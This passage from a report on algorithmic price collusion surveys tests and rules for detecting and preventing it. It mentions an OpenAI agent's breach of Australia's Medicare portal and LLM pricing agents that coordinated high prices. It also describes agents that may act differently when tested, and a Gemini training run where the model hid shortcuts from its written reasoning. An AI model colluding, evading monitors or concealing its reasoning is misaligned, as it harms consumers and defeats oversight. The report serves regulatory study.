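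Much of the anger was about what happened after the breach. OpenAI took months to disclose it, Kobie reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI* (2026). Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays in Canberra too. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of Parliament and outlined new safety measures, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

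Even if nobody planned the break-in, people decided when to report it. A legal duty to report such incidents promptly would apply to those decisions without requiring proof of what the agent intended or how much damage it did.

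## Detecting and preventing learned collusion

A duty to report incidents helps only if somebody notices them. A break-in leaves traces on another organisation's computer, but prices that two programs have learned to keep high look much like any other prices. How much an overseer can find out depends on whether it has access to market prices alone, one firm's records, the pricing program itself or a language model's written reasoning.

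### Searching prices for patterns

Competition authorities screen price data for patterns that cartels tend to leave. One common screen looks for prices that hardly move, because people in a cartel find it hard to agree on frequent changes. In *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2006), Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues compared prices before and after the collapse of a bid-rigging conspiracy over frozen perch. The average price fell by 16 percent, and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled.

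Learning programs leave a less distinctive pattern. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, about two thirds of sessions ended with constant prices, but costs and demand never changed in that market, so competing sellers would have charged constant prices too. A screen for stable prices would miss the remaining sessions, in which prices cycled. It would also miss Amazon merchants who use resetting tools, because their price cycles look like repeated price wars.

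Price levels are hard to interpret without knowing costs. In the standard duopoly, a price of 1.77 is 20 percent above the competitive level if each unit costs 1, but it is the competitive price if each unit costs 1.34. Even an authority that knew the costs could be misled, because prices can rise without collusion when one seller reacts faster than the other. Tests that examine one seller's prices at a time can miss coordination altogether. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for auctions, where comparing bidders is difficult because honest bids are also correlated.

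Screens are cheap and need no cooperation from firms, so they are a reasonable way to choose which markets to investigate, but they can't establish why prices are high.

### The regret test

An authority can use one firm's own records to check whether the firm could have earned more by charging different prices while everything else, including its rivals' prices, stayed the same. The extra profit it would have made per round is called regret.

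If both sellers in the standard duopoly charge the monopoly price of 1.925, each earns 0.337 per round. Either seller could have earned 0.412 by charging 1.662 while its rival stayed at 1.925, so each seller's regret is about 0.074 per round. If both charge the competitive price, regret is zero because neither could have earned more at another price.

The calculation is designed to exclude retaliation by a rival, even though this may have been a good reason for a seller not to undercut. A seller that keeps its price high to avoid a price war therefore shows regret, as does one that has never noticed that undercutting would raise its profit. This is a considerable advantage because the auditor does not have to determine whether learned prices depend on punishment.

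Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that every pricing algorithm should have to pass a test of this kind. They use a strict version called calibrated regret:

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [profit from σ(p_t) in round t − profit from p_t in round t]

Here T is the number of rounds, p_t is the price the seller charged in round t, and σ is a rule that replaces each price, wherever the seller used it, with some other price. A weaker version compares the seller's profit only with the profit from the best single price.

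An example from the same paper shows why the difference matters. Two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose the second seller always charges 0.66. The first seller can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

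| First seller's prices | Low-value customers | Other customers | Profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it charged | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.178 |
| Best single price | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.177 |
| Best replacement for each price | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.197 |

No single price would have earned more than the seller made, so the seller passes the weaker test. But charging 0.52 each time it charged 0.66 would have raised its profit by 0.019 per customer, or about 11 percent. Its discount for low-value customers kept the weaker test from detecting its failure to compete for the others.

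Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, prove that the weaker test can miss collusion even without such inside information. A seller can lead a common type of learning program into charging high prices. Both sellers then earn more than they would under competition, and neither could have earned more by always charging a single price. The seller that led the program would fail the stricter test.

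### What the regret test needs and what it misses

The auditor needs the price charged in each round, the quantity sold and the probability the program gave to each possible price. The probabilities matter because nobody observes how much a seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. If a program charges a certain price in 2 percent of rounds, the auditor counts each sale at that price fifty times to estimate how much the seller would have sold if it had charged that price in every round.

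The original test works only if the program tries every price at least occasionally. The 2025 version drops this requirement. For a price the program never tries, the auditor assumes sales would have been the same as at the next lower price it does try. Since sales normally fall as prices rise, this can overstate the seller's regret but not understate it, so a seller with poor records is more likely to fail.

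Both versions need a great deal of data. Suppose there are ten possible prices up to 1, the program tries each at least 1 percent of the time, and the target regret is 0.01. The formula in both papers then requires about 170 billion rounds for 95 percent confidence. A seller that changed its price every second would need more than 5,000 years. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that this is a large requirement and think the test is best suited to online markets with very frequent sales. The formula covers the worst case, and their simulations gave informative estimates after a million rounds, though without the guarantee of 95 percent confidence. Experimenting also costs the seller money, since trying each of ten prices at least 1 percent of the time can mean setting the price at random in a tenth of all rounds.

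A seller that passes has responded almost as well as it could to the market it faced. If every seller does so, prices approach the competitive level. But the result applies only to one set of records and does not show how the program would behave elsewhere. For example, a seller whose program tosses a coin to decide whether to collude will pass if the toss leads it to compete.

The test's main weakness is that the auditor may not know what a unit costs the seller, so the test uses whichever cost within a plausible range makes the seller look best. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning programs with no memory of past prices in the same market as the example. The programs usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the highest competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With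 a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible. Sellers can also pass by ignoring information that would have led them to charge less.

The test can also fail sellers that have not colluded. Suppose a slow seller charges 1.64 because a faster rival will follow it up to 1.54. Its regret is about 0.017, because 1.50 would have been better if the rival's price were fixed. Hartline and colleagues accept this kind of result because they consider programs that plan for their rivals' reactions a problem in themselves. Customers pay more in this example, so whether the result is a mistake depends on whether the law is meant to prevent collusion or high prices.

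### Testing a frozen policy

A firm's records cover only situations that arose. If an authority can query a program with learning switched off, it can also find out how the program would react to a price cut no rival has tried. The tests that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran on Q-learning programs could serve this purpose before a firm deploys its software.

One test pairs a pricing program with programs from other training runs. In the audit, most of the high prices disappeared under this test. A program that kept prices high with many different partners would be more worrying, because it could do the same in almost any market. But a drop in prices does not rule out collusion, since the program may still keep prices high with the rival it trained with.

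In another test, the auditor forces the rival's price down and then, separately, up. If the program retaliates only after the cut, it may have learned to deter undercutting. If it reacts the same way to both changes, as most of the audited programs did, the auditor needs further evidence before calling the reaction a punishment.

The most demanding test calculates a rival's best plan against the frozen policy. In the audit, this plan usually earned more than the rival's learned policy, so a better-informed rival could have exploited the program. An authority should also check the prices in that plan. If the plan keeps prices high, the program gives any capable competitor a reason to do the same, including one that never trained with it.

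This calculation is easy with 225 states. With four sellers, 15 prices and a memory of two periods, there are about 2.6 billion states, so an auditor would have to sample them and might miss the reactions that matter.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, offer a test for collusion that needs no information about costs, demand or even which prices are high. They draw each pair of last prices as a point, with an arrow to the pair that the two pricing programs would charge next. When sellers compete, most arrows lead straight to the competitive prices. When sellers punish undercutting and then resume cooperation, many routes first pass through the same point, where both charge a low price. The test counts the routes that pass through the busiest intermediate point.

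Eschenbaum and Meylahn compared all 101 equilibria in a market with three prices and nine points. The busiest point had only its own route in every competitive equilibrium, and at least five of eight possible routes in every fully collusive one. Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 prices, the number of routes at the busiest point had a correlation of 0.67 with the profit gain, which leaves more than half of the variation in profit gain unexplained.

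The test has no cutoff that works across markets, and a bottleneck does not prove punishment. In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, most trained pairs returned to the same prices from every starting point, after a price rise as well as a cut, and their paths back could easily share a bottleneck. The test also misses permanent punishment. In 27 of the 28 equilibria that Eschenbaum and Meylahn classify as competitive, sellers who started at a higher price could sustain it, but any departure would lead to permanently low prices. Learning rarely produced such policies in their simulations.

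All these tests examine a program at one point in time. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners and let them keep learning, prices rose again within tens of thousands of periods. If prices change every 15 minutes, 20,000 periods take about seven months, so a program could pass a test in January and be keeping prices high by August. An auditor could instead run the program together with its learning rule, as Luo and colleagues did over 10,000 rounds, but the result would still depend on which rivals the auditor chose.

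The authority also has to check that the firm uses the program it submitted. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that reduced emissions during official tests, and Hartline and colleagues warn that pricing software could likewise hide collusion from an inspector. A language model might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, even if its owner didn't plan this.

### Reading a language model's reasoning

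Language models often write out their reasoning before they choose a price. An overseer can search this text for plans to avoid a price war, expectations about a rival or proposals for a minimum price. The overseer can also check whether the text fits the model's behaviour.

Lee and Park (2026) made this comparison in *Faithful yet Collusive* with nine models, which set prices for 300 rounds in markets with two or three sellers. They extracted what each model treated as a cause in its reasoning, such as a rival's price affecting its own. They then used the prices and profits to estimate which factors helped predict later values, and scored how well the two sets of factors matched on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows five of the models.

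| Model | Profit gain, two sellers | Profit gain, three sellers | Match between reasoning and behaviour, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

A monitor that looked for mismatches would have treated Sonnet and Llama alike, even though Sonnet earned almost the full monopoly profit and Llama priced destructively low. It would have rated GPT-5 the safest of the nine models. Across the nine, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between the match and the profit gain.

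The content of the reasoning was more useful, because the two Claude models wrote about cooperating and priced accordingly. Someone reading their text could have spotted the coordination. The models described harmful behaviour accurately but didn't treat it as harmful, which is the opposite of what overseers usually fear.

Sonnet's low score may also reflect the method more than its reasoning. A seller's past prices can predict its rival's next price only if prices vary. Two sellers that both hold the monopoly price show no such link, even if each is watching the other closely. The results for three sellers come from six runs per model and varied widely between runs.

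Lee and Park also suggest giving an agent hypothetical moves by a rival to see whether it responds as its reasoning implies. They warn that an agent might change its reasoning once it detects the test. Simple word searches are also unreliable. In Lee's four-seller markets, the DeepSeek agents mentioned collusion most often but kept prices fairly low.

Developers can make written reasoning less informative by training on it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

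A developer of a pricing agent could easily make the same mistake, though the experiment did not involve pricing. Penalising every mention of a price war might produce a model that still avoids price wars but no longer writes about them. It would be safer to train the model on the prices it sets and not on its reasoning.

### Platform rules that reward price cuts

An online marketplace decides which sellers its customers see first. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest propose using this power to reward sellers that cut their prices. Their simpler rule gives prominence to sellers with low current prices. A dynamic version also depends on past prices, so a seller that cuts its price can keep some of the advantage after its rival responds. Their simulations with Q-learning programs suggest that lowering prices may require the dynamic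 version, even though it treats sellers unequally.

In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) compared both rules with a change to how the programs learn. They trained Q-learning programs in the standard duopoly under each rule, then removed the rule and measured the prices the programs set. The last column shows consumer surplus, calculated from the average prices.

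| Training condition | Average prices | Profit gain | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.81 and 1.82 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Prominence based on current prices | 1.45 and 1.72 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Prominence based on current and past prices | 1.52 and 1.57 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Penalty on retaliation | 1.47 and 1.47 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

The profit gain makes the platform rules look slightly better for customers than they were. Under the simpler rule, one seller charged less than the competitive price of 1.473 and the other charged much more. Their average profit was close to the competitive level, but customers recovered only about three quarters of the surplus they had lost. The comparison also does not show how well the rules work while a platform is applying them, as Johnson and colleagues intended.

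Prominence hurts customers who prefer the less prominent product. In the standard duopoly, if the platform showed only one seller, that seller would have to charge less than about 1.65 for customers to be better off than with two sellers charging 1.82. The platform also needs a reason to adopt the rule. A marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale may gain from extra sales at lower prices, but it may also gain from high prices. Petrol stations have no comparable platform that could apply such a rule.

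### Changing how programs learn

Sivachandran and Paleja penalize retaliation in the program's objective by subtracting from its profit an amount that depends on how differently it prices after a rival's low price than after a high one. They measure this difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

Suppose that after a low price from its rival, a program charges 1.53 with probability 0.8 and 1.78 with probability 0.2. After a high price, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The distance between the two distributions is (0.7 + 0.7)/2, or 0.7. With a penalty strength of 0.2, the program's reward falls by 0.14 in each period, compared with a profit of about 0.32 when both sellers charge 1.78. The program could avoid the penalty by using the same probabilities whatever its rival did.

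Two programs could also avoid the penalty by always charging the monopoly price. Sivachandran and Paleja therefore add artificial experiences to each program's learning, in which it undercuts its rival and the rival does not retaliate. These experiences had little effect alone, and the penalty alone only partly reduced the profit gain, but together they brought it close to zero.

A penalty strength of 0.05 made little difference, 0.1 helped somewhat, and 0.2 was enough with two sellers. With three sellers, 0.2 was only partly effective and 0.5 was needed. The method also lowered the prices set by programs based on neural networks, and it worked in a market where sellers choose quantities.

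Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a strong enough penalty removes every stable outcome that depends on punishment, but the proof covers only two sellers. It also excludes high prices with other causes, such as the coupled learning errors that Banchio and Mantegazza describe. The artificial experiences use the exact profit that undercutting would earn, which the researchers can calculate from the demand formula but a real firm would have to estimate.

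The penalty could also discourage ordinary competition. Even a seller that considers only the current round lowers its price somewhat when its rival does, and the penalty would apply to this response too. If costs or demand changed often, programs that avoided reacting to rivals might adapt badly. The experiments did not measure this drawback.

The largest obstacle is that firms have no reason to adopt a method that lowers their profits. Such methods include programs that also learn from prices they did not charge, which reached competitive prices in earlier simulations. An authority would have to require these methods and check that firms used them.

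Chassang and Ortner would leave the firm's algorithm unchanged but require a second program around it, which Hartline and colleagues call a "pricing wrapper". The wrapper would monitor the algorithm and adjust its prices to keep regret low, making the regret test a continuous control instead of a later inspection. It would still need data on the firm's true costs, and firms would resist it too because it would remove the extra profit from high prices.

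### Limits on shared data

Authorities can also restrict the competitor data that pricing programs use. The RealPage settlement keeps competitors' recent confidential data out of most rent recommendations and, according to DLA Piper (2026), requires a court-appointed monitor. The settlement's effect on rents is not yet clear.

Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 a month per flat gives a rough idea of how much a limit on shared data could lower rents. The limit could help whether rents rose because of coordination or only because landlords knew more about demand. But it might also make landlords slower to cut rents and fill empty flats in a recession.

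Simulations give mixed results on hiding information about rivals. When Sivachandran and Paleja gave programs only a noisy view of how much their rivals produced, profits fell but stayed well above the competitive level. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found that programs that could see only their own last price kept prices high even with new partners. Hiding rivals' prices can therefore fail to prevent high prices, or even make them more robust.

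Limits on confidential data also don't affect programs that learn from public prices. An authority could stop publishing petrol prices, but drivers would find it harder to compare stations, so each station would have less to gain from charging less. Delaying the data only for pricing software would be better in principle but hard to enforce, because a program can read the same website as a driver.

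### Records that could identify a responsible party

Most of these methods can at best show that prices were too high or that a program helped to keep them there. Deciding who should answer for it requires records of what people chose and what they knew. A firm that uses a pricing agent would have to keep at least the following, and its vendor would have to supply some of it:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
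|---|---|
| The agent's goal, prompt, cost figures and price limits, with the name of whoever set them | Did the firm ask for high prices or overstate its costs? |
| The exact version of the program behind each price, including updates | Did the developer or vendor make a change that raised prices? |
| The data the program received and their source | Did it use a competitor's confidential information? |
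| Each price, the probabilities of the alternatives and the resulting sales | Could the seller have earned more by charging less? |
| Messages to other agents, and written reasoning in its original form | Did an agent propose or accept an agreement? |
| Test results, margin reports, warnings and overrides, with names and dates | Who knew that prices had risen, and who left the program running? |

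Hartline and colleagues suggest that third-party pricing software could log the costs that firms enter into it. This would close much of the gap in the regret test, because a seller could no longer justify a high price with a cost it had never entered. They also suggest using cryptographic methods to prove that a program drew each price from the probabilities it recorded. A cryptographic fingerprint of the program would let an auditor confirm that the version under test is the one that set the prices.

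Firms will probably worry more about trade secrets and creating evidence against themselves than about storage. A retailer that reprices 10,000 products every 15 minutes sets 960,000 prices a day, and at a thousand characters each, the records would take up about a gigabyte. A rule would need to fix how long firms keep the records and treat missing ones as a violation, because otherwise firms with something to hide would keep very few.

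*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) lists leniency programmes and whistleblower rewards among the tools authorities use against human cartels. A leniency programme typically reduces or cancels the penalty for the first member to confess. Leniency works less well against learned collusion because the managers may have nothing to confess. Rewards could still encourage a vendor's engineers to come forward, since they may see margins rise at several customers after an update and would know which records to ask for.

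Suppose margins at two petrol chains rise in March although their costs have not changed. An investigator with both chains' pricing programs and data could replay the month in a simulated market, first with one chain's February program and then with the other's. If restoring one chain's old program brings prices down, the update to that program is the likely cause. The chains cannot simply exchange these records, because sharing confidential pricing information could itself be evidence of an agreement, so a court or competition authority would have to hold both sets.

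The replay may also show that restoring either chain's old program lowers prices, which means neither update alone would have raised them. In that case, the rise can't be traced to a single vendor from the version histories. The margin reports become the most useful evidence, because they show when each chain's managers learned of the rise and what they did next.
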